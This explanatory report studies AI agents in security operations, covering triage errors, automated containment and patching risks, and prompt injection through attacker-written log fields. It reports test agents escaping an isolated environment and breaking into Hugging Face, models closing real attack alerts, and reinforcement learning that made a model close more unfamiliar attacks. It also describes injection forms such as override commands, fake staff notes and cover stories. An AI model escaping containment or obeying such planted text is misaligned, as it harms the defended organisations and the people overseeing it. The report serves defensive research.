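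So the improvement probably came mostly from how the investigator worked, including its instructions. These describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and tell the investigator to try different searches when the first ones find little. They also warn that for scans, the alert text may be the only signal. If the investigator's way of working does explain the improvement, SOCs could get most of the benefit from the investigator alone, which used less than a fifth as much text as the full system.

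In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a system with separate agent roles on investigations recorded in working SOCs. They report a false positive rate of 14.2% for their system, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with tools, but its typical time per alert was 152 seconds rather than 45. Their main results give no separate miss rate, and their definition of the false positive rate is confusing because it refers to wrong "non-actionable" verdicts, which most people would call misses.

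#### Two web-server rules

AIDA's result has a serious limitation, because a one-line filter would have done better on the same sample. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for rejected web requests, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms.

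Nobody could have known this in advance, and in many companies such errors also have innocent causes. But it means that the test provides little evidence of how well AIDA can tell similar-looking attacks and accidents apart. The hint about scans in the investigator's instructions also fits this test very well, and the researchers had adjusted those instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Outside the web scans there were only five attack alerts, three from scans of other services and two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. AIDA missed four of the five. That is too few alerts for a conclusion, but the two about administrator rights are the kind a SOC would least want to miss.

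The results from a second scenario, which included data theft, password cracking and commands run remotely, are somewhat reassuring. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms. It missed one alert because the investigator searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles assumed there was nothing more to find. This scenario comes from the same family of datasets, so a test on an unrelated company's logs would be more convincing.

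If anything, the limitation makes the results of the five original designs look worse, because those designs missed at least 40% of the attacks in a test where a one-line filter would have caught nearly all of them.

### Do better models solve the problem?

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind current models, so it's fair to ask whether these failures are already history. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, compared four models on 135 network alerts, 55 of them real attacks. Adding up their two datasets gives:

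| Model | Attacks missed, of 55 | Harmless alerts called attacks, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 34 |

The choice of model affects the results. GPT-5 had the best overall accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed two fewer attacks. Missed attacks matter more than overall accuracy if the agent closes alerts without human review, though a difference of two is too small to rank the models with any confidence.

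These miss rates are far lower than those of the five designs, but the task was much easier. Each alert came with a file of the relevant network traffic, so the model never had to search for evidence. The larger dataset also keeps harmless and malicious traffic in separate files, so a model could often get the right answer by checking whether anything in the file looked malicious, without identifying what had caused the alert.

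Jajodia and colleagues also gave 11 models a harder task, which was to answer 229 questions about 25 full incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average incident, but solved only eight incidents completely. An early error often led to later ones. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic could not answer any question about the PDF.

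The newer models were much more persistent. GPT-4o gave up on about 26% of the questions, typically after four or five failed attempts, whereas GPT-5 tried other approaches and gave up on 0.4%. This persistence should help when a search returns nothing. But GPT-5 still answered 15% of the questions incorrectly, and an agent can wrongly close an alert after reaching a confident wrong answer as well as after giving up.

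A more recent test suggests that searching is still the weak point. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents built on 11 models investigated reconstructed attacks across 16.4 million log records. It counted only attack steps for which the available logs held enough evidence. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of those steps, and the records cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. The agents had to reconstruct entire attacks, so these figures are not miss rates for triage, but they show that agents can fail to find much of the evidence in the logs they search.

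### Attacks erased in a simulated company

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides the best evidence on a current model. It tests Gemini 4 and a cheaper Gemini model, flash-lite, in an entirely simulated company of 200 people. Canale modelled the company on Google's published descriptions of its own infrastructure and injected 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them.

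Canale measures erased attacks as well as closed alerts. One attack may set off several alerts, and if the model closes one, an analyst can still find the attack through another. Canale counts an attack as erased only when the model has closed every alert that the detection software raised for it.

In a two-day run, the detection software caught 39 of 73 attacks and produced 32.7 false alarms a day. Canale then let a model close any alert it judged harmless with at least 70% confidence:

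| | False alarms a day | Attacks erased, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is what an overloaded SOC wants, but one also removed 44% of the detected attacks and the other 31%. A SOC that looked only at its queue would consider both models very successful.

Every event the models cited was in the material they had received, so they must have classified real traces of an attack as harmless. When Gemini 4 could investigate with search tools, the number of erased attacks fell to nine, but false alarms rose to 9.3 a day. Canale also found that misleading text from an attacker could increase the losses, and that a fixed policy on what the model may close could greatly reduce them.

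Whether 12 erased attacks is a bad result depends on how many the analysts would have missed without the model. If they could have read every alert, the model is responsible for all 12 losses. If they could have read only half, chosen at random, they might have missed more than 12. Neither Canale nor Tsegai and colleagues gave the same alerts to human analysts, so their results can't be compared directly with a tired analyst's.

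The simulation also had far more attacks than a real company would, about 49 a day for 200 people. Its logs were more complete than those of most organisations, which should make triage easier. When Canale withheld the tables linking people to their devices and accounts, flash-lite's pipeline found 21% of the attacks instead of 30%, with no fewer false alarms.

#### Training a model to close more

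A SOC might hope to fix this by training a model on its own past alerts. Canale tried this with Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on local hardware. Canale first trained the model on labelled examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To test the model on unfamiliar attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of the training and gave it 83 alerts from them. After learning from examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed more of them in all six runs, between 43% and 86%.

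Canale's suggested explanation lies in the scoring. The main part of the score for each answer was:

| Answer | If the alert is harmless | If it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | +1 | −1 |
| Send it for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing the alert scores (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average, and sending it for review scores 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores better whenever *p* is below 0.4. A model that learned this perfectly would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, whereas Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold was about 9%. An unfamiliar attack probably looks less suspicious to the model than a familiar one, so the model is more likely to close it.

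This fits the results, but Canale presents it as a hypothesis. Making the penalty for closing an attack alert five times larger did not reliably help. The model closed 43% and 70% of the unfamiliar attack alerts in two runs, compared with 57% and 68% before the change. This may be partly due to the training method, which compares each answer with others to the same alert and rescales the differences. If every answer is either "close" or "review", a large penalty produces the same adjustment as a small one.

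A SOC that tested its agent only on attacks it already knew could have missed the damage and concluded that the agent had improved. When Canale trained the model on all the attack types and tested it on those same types, reinforcement learning appeared to help, as the share of attack alerts the model wrongly closed fell from 26.9% to 15.6%.

Training the model on the labelled examples a second time worked better. The model then wrongly closed 13% of the unfamiliar attack alerts, while still closing 89% of the false alarms. But none of the trained models produced a usable estimate of *p*. Their training examples all gave a confidence of 0.9, so the models output 0.9 for every alert, including the attacks they closed.

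## Containment and patching: how a defensive action causes damage

A triage agent that wrongly closes an alert doesn't change the company's systems. If the agent can also contain threats, and it mistakes harmless activity for an attack, it can stop people from working or take down a service that thousands of customers use. It can cause the same damage after a correct verdict if it shuts off a machine that other systems rely on.

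### What each response stops

The agent isolates a machine by sending its identifier to the EDR software with an isolation request. The EDR program on the machine then blocks every network connection except the one to its control service. On an employee's laptop, this stops email and shared files. Isolating a server also stops the services it provides to other machines, which the alert may not mention. A directory server, for example, may check passwords for hundreds of other programs. A second command releases the machine, usually within minutes, but any jobs that failed during isolation have to run again. If the machine can reach the control service only through the company's VPN, isolation may also block the release command, in which case someone has to go to the machine in person.

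Disabling an account usually takes two requests. The first blocks new logins but may leave existing sessions open, because the user's apps hold temporary login tokens that often last an hour or so. The agent therefore has to revoke the sessions as well, and even then an app that rarely checks its tokens may let a thief keep using it for a while. An employee whose account is disabled loses access to every app that uses the company login and will probably complain within minutes. Disabling a service account, which a program uses to log in to other programs, may stop the nightly backups, and nobody may notice until they need a backup. Re-enabling an account takes seconds, but replacing a stolen password or key takes much longer because every program that holds the old one needs the new one.

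Blocking an address adds one rule to a firewall, and deleting the rule undoes it. But an address doesn't identify a person. A mobile operator may put thousands of customers behind one address, and an attacker can use many addresses. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* (2026) summarises an intrusion from May that the security company Sysdig attributed to an AI agent. The attacker used stolen cloud credentials through 11 Cloudflare addresses, so blocking one would have left ten others. Cloudflare's network also carries a great deal of legitimate traffic.

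When EDR software quarantines a file, it moves the file to a place where no program can open it. The software often recognises the file by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, so one request can remove the file from every machine in the company. This is very useful against malware, but it is very harmful if the file belongs to the payroll program. An administrator can restore the file with another request, as long as the machines still start without it.

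To apply a patch, the agent tells a deployment tool to install a new version of a program, and usually to restart it. The service is down during the restart, and other programs may fail afterwards if they relied on the old behaviour. Rolling back the patch brings back the vulnerability, and can be difficult if the new version has already converted the database. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside the system.

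### How a false alarm spreads

Suppose four servers handle a company's logins, each running at 70% of its capacity. A maintenance script runs on all four at night, and the agent mistakes it for an attack. It isolates the first server, and the load on the other three rises to about 93%, so nothing visibly breaks. It then isolates the second, and the remaining two would have to run at 140%. Logins start to fail across the company, including for apps unrelated to the alert. An agent that assesses the harm of each isolation separately can miss this, because the second isolation does far more harm than the first.

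The damage can then grow by itself. Apps that fail to log in try again, which adds to the load. A burst of failed logins also looks like someone guessing passwords, so the agent's own action can trigger new alerts, and the agent may respond by disabling accounts.

Engineers call this kind of overload a cascading failure. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb compares it to a broken traffic light at a busy junction. Cars back up, drivers turn into the surrounding streets, and soon the whole area is stuck.

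Automated defences have harmed legitimate users. In April 2010, a faulty update led McAfee's antivirus software to identify svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. The software quarantined the file, and many Windows XP machines lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. In April 2025, Microsoft cancelled some login tokens that it had recorded by mistake, and this set off false warnings that users' credentials might have leaked. Administrators at many organisations reported locked accounts. A language-model agent with the same tools could do the same damage, although neither case involved one.

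### Provoking a lockout

An attacker can also trigger a defensive response on purpose, sometimes without breaking in. If a login system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone with a list of 1,000 employees' usernames can lock them all out with 5,000 login attempts.

Automatic address blocking has a similar weakness. An attacker can send traffic with a forged source address, such as the company's payment processor's, and a firewall that reacts to the traffic may block the real processor. Forging the address doesn't work for connections that need a reply, because the reply goes to the address's real owner, but some alerts fire before a reply is needed.

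An intruder who already has a foothold could copy well-known malware onto the payment server without intending to run it. The EDR alert would be correct, but if the agent responded by isolating the server, it would cause the outage the intruder wanted.

Better detection doesn't solve this problem. The cost rule counts the interruption as a loss only when the alert is false, but here the alert is true and the attacker's aim is to cause the interruption. An intruder might also get the administrators locked out first, so that nobody can reverse later lockouts.

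It's unclear whether an attacker can trigger a lockout more easily with an agent than with a playbook. An agent is less predictable than a fixed limit of five wrong passwords, but it reacts to more kinds of evidence, and the attacker can keep trying until it locks an account. Setting blocks to expire automatically limits the damage. A SOC can also exempt its most important accounts from automatic lockouts, but those are the accounts an attacker would most like to steal.

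### The case for acting without waiting

Attackers often move faster than a SOC can get an alert to a person. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the shortest was 27 seconds. An analyst who needs 15 minutes to examine a login could finish before the average intruder moved to another system, but only if the alert came promptly and nothing else was in the queue, and no analyst could finish before the fastest one did. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes another intrusion in which the attacker began taking data out within four minutes.

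Some criminals specialise in breaking in, then hand their access to another group, which may install ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the break-in. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such handovers occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The 22-second figure is a good reason to take minor infections seriously, but much weaker evidence of how quickly a typical intruder does damage.

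Some intruders also stay hidden for a long time. Mandiant found that the median time before an intrusion was detected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities. Fast containment can't help until a person or program notices the attack. All these figures come from companies that sell detection and response, but the basic argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If an intruder can reach a second machine within minutes, a response that waits until morning will have to cover more machines.

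#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced, in an isolated test environment (OpenAI, 2026). The agents found a way onto the internet and looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face's servers. Because these agents were attackers, the case is evidence about how much time defenders have, not about how often a defensive agent gets containment wrong.

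Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions. The campaign lasted about four and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of those days, from 11 July until the company cut off access on 13 July.

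OpenAI's technical report says that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one dataset-processing worker to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). This was the most important part of the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that on Saturday 11 July the agents had full control of one server at 19:53 UTC and joined the company's private network at 21:23. At 22:43, they used a stolen credential that, because of a configuration mistake, gave them administrator rights over several clusters.

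According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that triages security signals first flagged the attack. But noze reports that the severity of the alerts stayed too low, even though several security tools produced signals. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

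If a defensive agent had isolated the first worker at once, it would have disrupted Hugging Face very little, since one dataset worker is far less important than a payment server. But this might not have stopped the attack, because other attacking agents repeated the technique and eventually ran code on 41 workers. To end the attack, Hugging Face also had to close the flaw in its dataset processing.

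By late Saturday evening, small responses would have achieved much less. The agents had obtained a signing key that let them create valid identity tokens, so disabling individual accounts would not have kept them out. They sent commands through more than a hundred temporary addresses on a public web service, so blocking addresses would not have worked well either. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had disguised their traffic. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials widely. The delay made the eventual response larger and more disruptive, which is a strong argument for quick containment.

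When the company's staff submitted the attack commands to hosted commercial models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. Any SOC agent that depends on a hosted model might stop working in the middle of an incident for the same reason.

#### A missed chance to stop the test

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open network services. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using Artifactory, the software that supplied their packages, to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

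The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI took the compromised copy offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the public internet again. These measures had closed specific holes, but the incident response leaders had not understood how the agents were communicating.

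Staff responded much more broadly after another alert on 19 July. They ended six workloads that the models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also stopped the test and, at first, denied outbound network access to every workload in that research environment. OpenAI accepted that its new restrictions would slow research.

OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the first signals could have triggered an earlier response. Pausing the test on 27 June would have wasted some computing time and delayed some results, which seems a small loss even if the alert had been harmless. People were available, looked at the evidence, and chose to wait. An automatic pause could have done better, although it would also have interrupted tests that were working as intended.

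### Products that contain attacks by themselves

Suppliers already sell agents that act this quickly. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that contains identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. The agent has been on general sale since July and is meant to act only on "high-confidence" threats.

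Disabling accounts is a sensible place to start, since most wrong lockouts do little harm and can be reversed. But "high-confidence" is the supplier's description, and a model's stated confidence can be worthless, as it was for Canale's trained models. A buyer would do better to ask how many of the accounts the agent disabled belonged to employees doing their jobs, and how many were service accounts.

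InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system at a large telecom operator in which several agents work together to protect the 5G core, the central part of the operator's mobile network. By the article's self-reported figures, the system cut the average times to detect and respond to threats by 40%, and the human work required by a factor of 12.

A 40% cut in response time is substantial, but its value depends on the starting point. If responses had taken 50 minutes on average, they would now take 30, still slightly longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time. The gain also may not come from acting without approval. The article argues that the bottleneck in an experienced SOC is usually keeping detection rules up to date, so better rules may explain much of the improvement. Average response time also doesn't measure whether responses were correct, because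 a mistaken lockout that takes five seconds lowers the average too.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of outages hit US banks, airlines, Microsoft's email service and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *Washington Sun* report based on three unnamed people. They said that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI models had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

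*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked badly implemented patches to the NSA and bank outages. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 24 November the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed AI-related security patching for recent banking problems.

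The public explanations were more varied. Walker reports that Chase blamed an internal software bug, while the aviation regulator blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity. The NSA cited "scheduled routine maintenance", according to Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026).

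Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) says the official explanations contradict the *Sun*'s account. It rates the claim about what Congress heard as misleading, and the idea that AI-driven patching caused the whole wave as unproven. The "unproven" rating seems right. The "misleading" rating is less convincing, because a patch can introduce a software bug and routine maintenance often includes patching. Crosscheck also published its verdicts six days before Moynihan's explanation appeared. Rushed patches probably contributed to some of the bank outages, but there is little reason to think they caused every failure that week. Fong-Jones thought the incidents had very little in common.

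None of these accounts describes an AI agent installing a patch. PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the bank assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to fix flaws discovered by Anthropic's Mythos and other models. This suggests that people are doing the work, though it doesn't rule out agents applying some of the changes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing, but Walker reports no specific case. The outages are therefore evidence about the danger of hurried defensive changes and should not be counted as agent errors.

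Installing more patches raises the risk of damage, even if each patch is as safe as before. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix independently has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important. The chance of at least one serious failure is then about 16% for 170 fixes and about 75% for 1,400. No real organisation needs all of Microsoft's fixes, and real failures are not independent, but a larger batch needs more testing. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

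Having an agent install the patches would save those 4,000 people a lot of work, but it wouldn't by itself show which other systems a patch might break. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that a model finds a flaw in seconds, but the person who approves the fix sees a recommendation without seeing the systems it affects. An agent might help by first testing patches on copies of those systems. Without such tests, it could install bad patches faster than people do. Waiting is also risky, because attackers have similar tools and can look for the same flaws while the bank is still testing.

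## Evidence written by the attacker: how logs and messages steer an agent

An attacker can trigger an account lockout by entering five wrong passwords. If the defence uses a language-model agent, the attacker can also try to change what the agent does by placing text in the data it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Security agents are unusually exposed to this because they read records of attacks, and attackers choose many of the words in those records.

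### Fields that the attacker fills in

When a browser asks a server for a page, it sends a "user agent", a line of text that normally names the browser. Whoever sends the request can put anything in that line, and the server usually logs it. The same is true of the name someone types at a login prompt, the body of an email, the name of an uploaded file and the command line of a program that an intruder runs. If a SOC stopped recording these fields, it would often lose the best evidence of an attack.

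In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) compare planting text in logs with planting it on a web page, where the attacker has to wait for a model to open the page. An attacker who probes a company's server needs no password and no further step, because the company's own logging delivers the text to the agent. One request can carry both the attack and the text meant to excuse it.

Older tools have a version of this problem. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in fail2ban, a rule-based program that bans addresses after failed logins. The login service records usernames exactly as typed, so an attacker could put someone else's address in the username and make fail2ban ban that address.

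A programmer can fix that flaw by making fail2ban read the log line correctly. A language model has no equally simple fix, because it receives its instructions, the alert and the attacker's words as one stretch of text and has to work out which parts to obey. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a program to use its authority on the outsider's behalf.

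### From a web request to a closed alert

Suppose an attacker tests a web shop for a flaw that would expose its customer database, and writes in the user-agent header that the request belongs to an approved security test. The server rejects the request and logs it, including the note. The SIEM collects the log line and raises an alert, and the agent's program puts the alert, with the note, in the model's context. If the model treats the note as true, it produces a tool call that closes the alert. The attacker has never had access to the agent and may not know which model the company uses.

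The note can also take effect much later. It stays in the SIEM as long as the logs do, so an agent investigating a different alert a week later may retrieve it in a search.

Karanjai and colleagues tested this on three commercial models with 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would process only fragments, still worked 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

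Besides getting the agent to close an alert, an attacker could send it after a decoy, prevent it from reaching any conclusion, or direct its tools against the company, according to Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON hacking conference.

### Commands and cover stories

An attacker can plant a command to mark the alert harmless, or a cover story that gives the model a false reason to do so. For example, an intruder who uses emergency access might write "routine maintenance" in the box where engineers give their reason for using it.

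Developers often instruct a model to treat everything in a log as data, not instructions. A model that followed this perfectly would ignore every planted command, but a false cover story could still mislead it, because the story is data. The same story might also fool a human analyst.

Attackers already write text for AI models to read. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott describe phishing emails caught by their employer, the email security company Sublime Security. The attackers hid a real Adidas newsletter in one email and part of a romance novel in another, in type too small or too pale for a person to notice. They apparently hoped that enough ordinary text would make the whole email look ordinary to a model. The company seldom sees explicit commands, and Bertiger and Wescott put them at less than 1%. According to IT Brew's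 *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott had found a few dozen cases of hidden filler text in one week but had not seen the trick work, although a company can't easily count the emails that fooled it.

Attackers have explicitly tried to steer AI scanners with hidden text in emails. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden instructions to classify it as benign. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) report that Sublime's software caught a phishing campaign whose hidden text imitated browser data and was partly written in the voice of an AI assistant.

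#### Reassuring the reviewer, or burying the evidence

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) measures a related trick. In March, the company found a script on its platform with thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. It then inserted similar claims into 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive, and asked seven models to judge the scripts.

Without the claims, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. Detection fell to 53.3% when the claims made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to at least 97.9% when the claims made up more than a quarter, because so much reassurance looked suspicious.

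The fall is probably less important than it looks. Claims make up a tiny share of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models did badly on large files anyway. Without claims, they detected only 17.6% of scripts over 3 MB, and adding 20 claims lowered this to 12.3%. In scripts under 100 KB, adding 20 claims raised detection from 94.1% to 99.0%. An attacker would therefore gain much more by burying malicious lines in a large, legitimate code library than by adding claims that the code is safe.

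When a script contained 1,000 claims, some of the strongest models returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. If the surrounding program lets a script through when it receives no verdict, an attacker can get one through without the model judging it safe.

### Planted text against an older model

Pandey and Bhujang compared several kinds of planted text on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to label a log, summarise it or recommend a response. The text took four forms:

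- a plain command to disregard earlier instructions
- a note falsely claiming to come from the SOC's own staff
- an imitation of the log's structure, as if the log had ended and a verdict followed
- a command made to look like encoded data

With three tasks and four levels of defence, this made 48 combinations. Each used 120 malicious logs containing planted text and 80 harmless logs without it. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log harmless, left the attack out of a summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing. The average success rates were:

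| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marking, plus a few fixed forms of answer | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

These averages understate how well the attacks would work in practice, because they include two kinds of text that rarely worked. The plain command never got a malicious log labelled harmless, and the encoded-looking command failed at every task. A sensible attacker would use the other two, false staff notes and imitated structure. Without defences, the false staff notes got 68% of malicious logs labelled harmless. The imitated structure spoiled 96% of summaries and turned 39% of recommendations into advice to do nothing.

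If the attacker uses the most successful text for each task, the average success rate is about 68% without defences. Restricting the model to a few fixed answers lowers the rate to 30%, but the model can still choose the wrong answer. The phrase filter lowers it to 26%, which is too close to 30% to show which defence is better.

Summaries were the weakest task, and their failures are hard to detect automatically. When the imitated structure misled the model, the model usually omitted the attack, softened its description or concluded that nobody needed to act. It hardly ever explicitly called the activity "benign", so a program that searched the summaries for that word would miss nearly all of these failures. An analyst who read only the summary would have little reason to open the log.

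The recommendations failed less often, but when one did, an agent that acted on it would leave the attacker alone. Even when answers had to follow fixed forms, false staff notes led to recommendations to do nothing for 20% of the malicious logs.

All these results come from one small, old model, with artificial logs and no tools. Even so, the best-known form of prompt injection had already become much less effective. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier published findings predicted that, without defences, plain commands would get 92% of malicious logs labelled harmless, but the actual figure was zero.

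### Cover stories against Gemini 4

Canale tested planted text on much newer models in the same simulated company, where Gemini 4 had already erased some attacks without any help from the attacker. The first test added fixed strings, such as commands and a fake tool call, to fields an attacker can write, and compared each case with the same case without them. When every such field in an attack's own events contained a string, flash-lite closed one case because of the text and Gemini 4 closed none. The added text instead led Gemini 4 to call such cases malicious. The test was too small to prove that commands never work.

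In the second test, the attacker could learn from failed attempts. A language model wrote text for the fields the attacker controlled, saw only the triage model's verdict, and tried again if the case stayed open. Canale ran the test with and without a fixed rule that let the triage model close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9.

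| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a field the attacker can write | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Left for the attacker to try | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |
| Closed despite the fixed rule | 30% within eight | 8% within four |

The winning texts were cover stories rather than commands, presenting the activity as an authorised debugging session, an automated health check or maintenance with a ticket number. They led Gemini 4 to close four of the 24 cases, and two of those closures also passed the fixed rule. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the better model could clearly still be misled. The attacker was flash-lite on a limited budget, so a stronger one might have done better.

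A real attacker would have a harder time because a SOC doesn't announce its verdicts. Experimenting on a live system would also be risky, since more than 80% of the attempts led the triage models to label the case malicious. But an attacker could rehearse on a different model. Canale reused the cover stories on a version of Qwen3-4B trained on labelled alerts. This model closed 28% of cases without planted text, 28% with the fixed strings, and between 36% and 40% with cover stories written for the Gemini models, so the stories carried over to a new model, though the effect was modest.

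Canale then attacked a complete system in which the model had authority over far fewer alerts. Only eight of the attacks that depended on the model's verdict included a field the attacker could write to. The model closed one of these without any planted text when Canale rescored it, and the attacker erased none of the other seven. Twice a cover story got an alert closed, but the attack had set off another alert that the attacker could not write to. This is encouraging, but seven cases is a small sample. An attacker with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

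#### What reconciles the two studies

In both studies, the planted text that worked was text the model could mistake for part of the evidence, such as a colleague's note, an earlier verdict or a reason for the activity. Planted text often worked on gpt-4o-mini, but plain commands did badly. The fixed strings tested against Gemini 4 were mostly commands, and they did nothing for the attacker.

The models also had different amounts of information. gpt-4o-mini judged each log by itself, with little other evidence to weigh against a false note. Gemini 4 received up to 25 events for each alert, along with facts about the person or machine involved. It is also a much stronger model, and neither study shows how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the extra information.

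Models will probably keep getting better at ignoring attackers' commands. Cover stories are harder to eliminate because many similar explanations are true. Engineers do run debugging sessions on live servers, and a model that never believed them would raise a false alarm every time.

The best remedy is probably to check the claim against a record that the attacker can't write. If the note cites a ticket, the agent can look up whether the ticket exists, who opened it and whether it covers that server. An intruder who can open tickets could defeat this check, but that takes more access than sending a web request. Requiring positive evidence of harmlessness, as the AIDA triage system does, is not enough by itself, since a cover story can supply that evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support a harmless verdict. A team could go further and reject any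 dismissal based only on fields an outsider could have filled in.

### When the agent can run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that had tools and read cloud logs and error reports to find and fix faults. Their data and powers were similar to those of agents in a SOC, though the work was different. Shah planted 32 harmful commands, some presented as the documented fix for an error, and tested each one five times on eight models. A test program intercepted the agents' commands before they could do damage.

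Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Disguising the command made a large difference, as GPT-4o resisted one with an obvious override in all five trials but issued another that cited an invented procedure number in all five. A false reference to company procedure is also a cover story, but it leads the agent to make a harmful change rather than overlook one.

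Recognising planted text didn't always stop a model from issuing risky commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the text in 71.9% of trials but issued risky commands of its own in 19.4%, compared with none when the logs contained no planted text. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Commercial filters hardly helped. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 planted commands and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text without the log formatting around it. Telling the agents to report their findings and not fix anything worked much better, and most models then almost never issued planted commands. Llama still did so in 30% of trials, which is a good reason to remove the tool as well as forbid its use.

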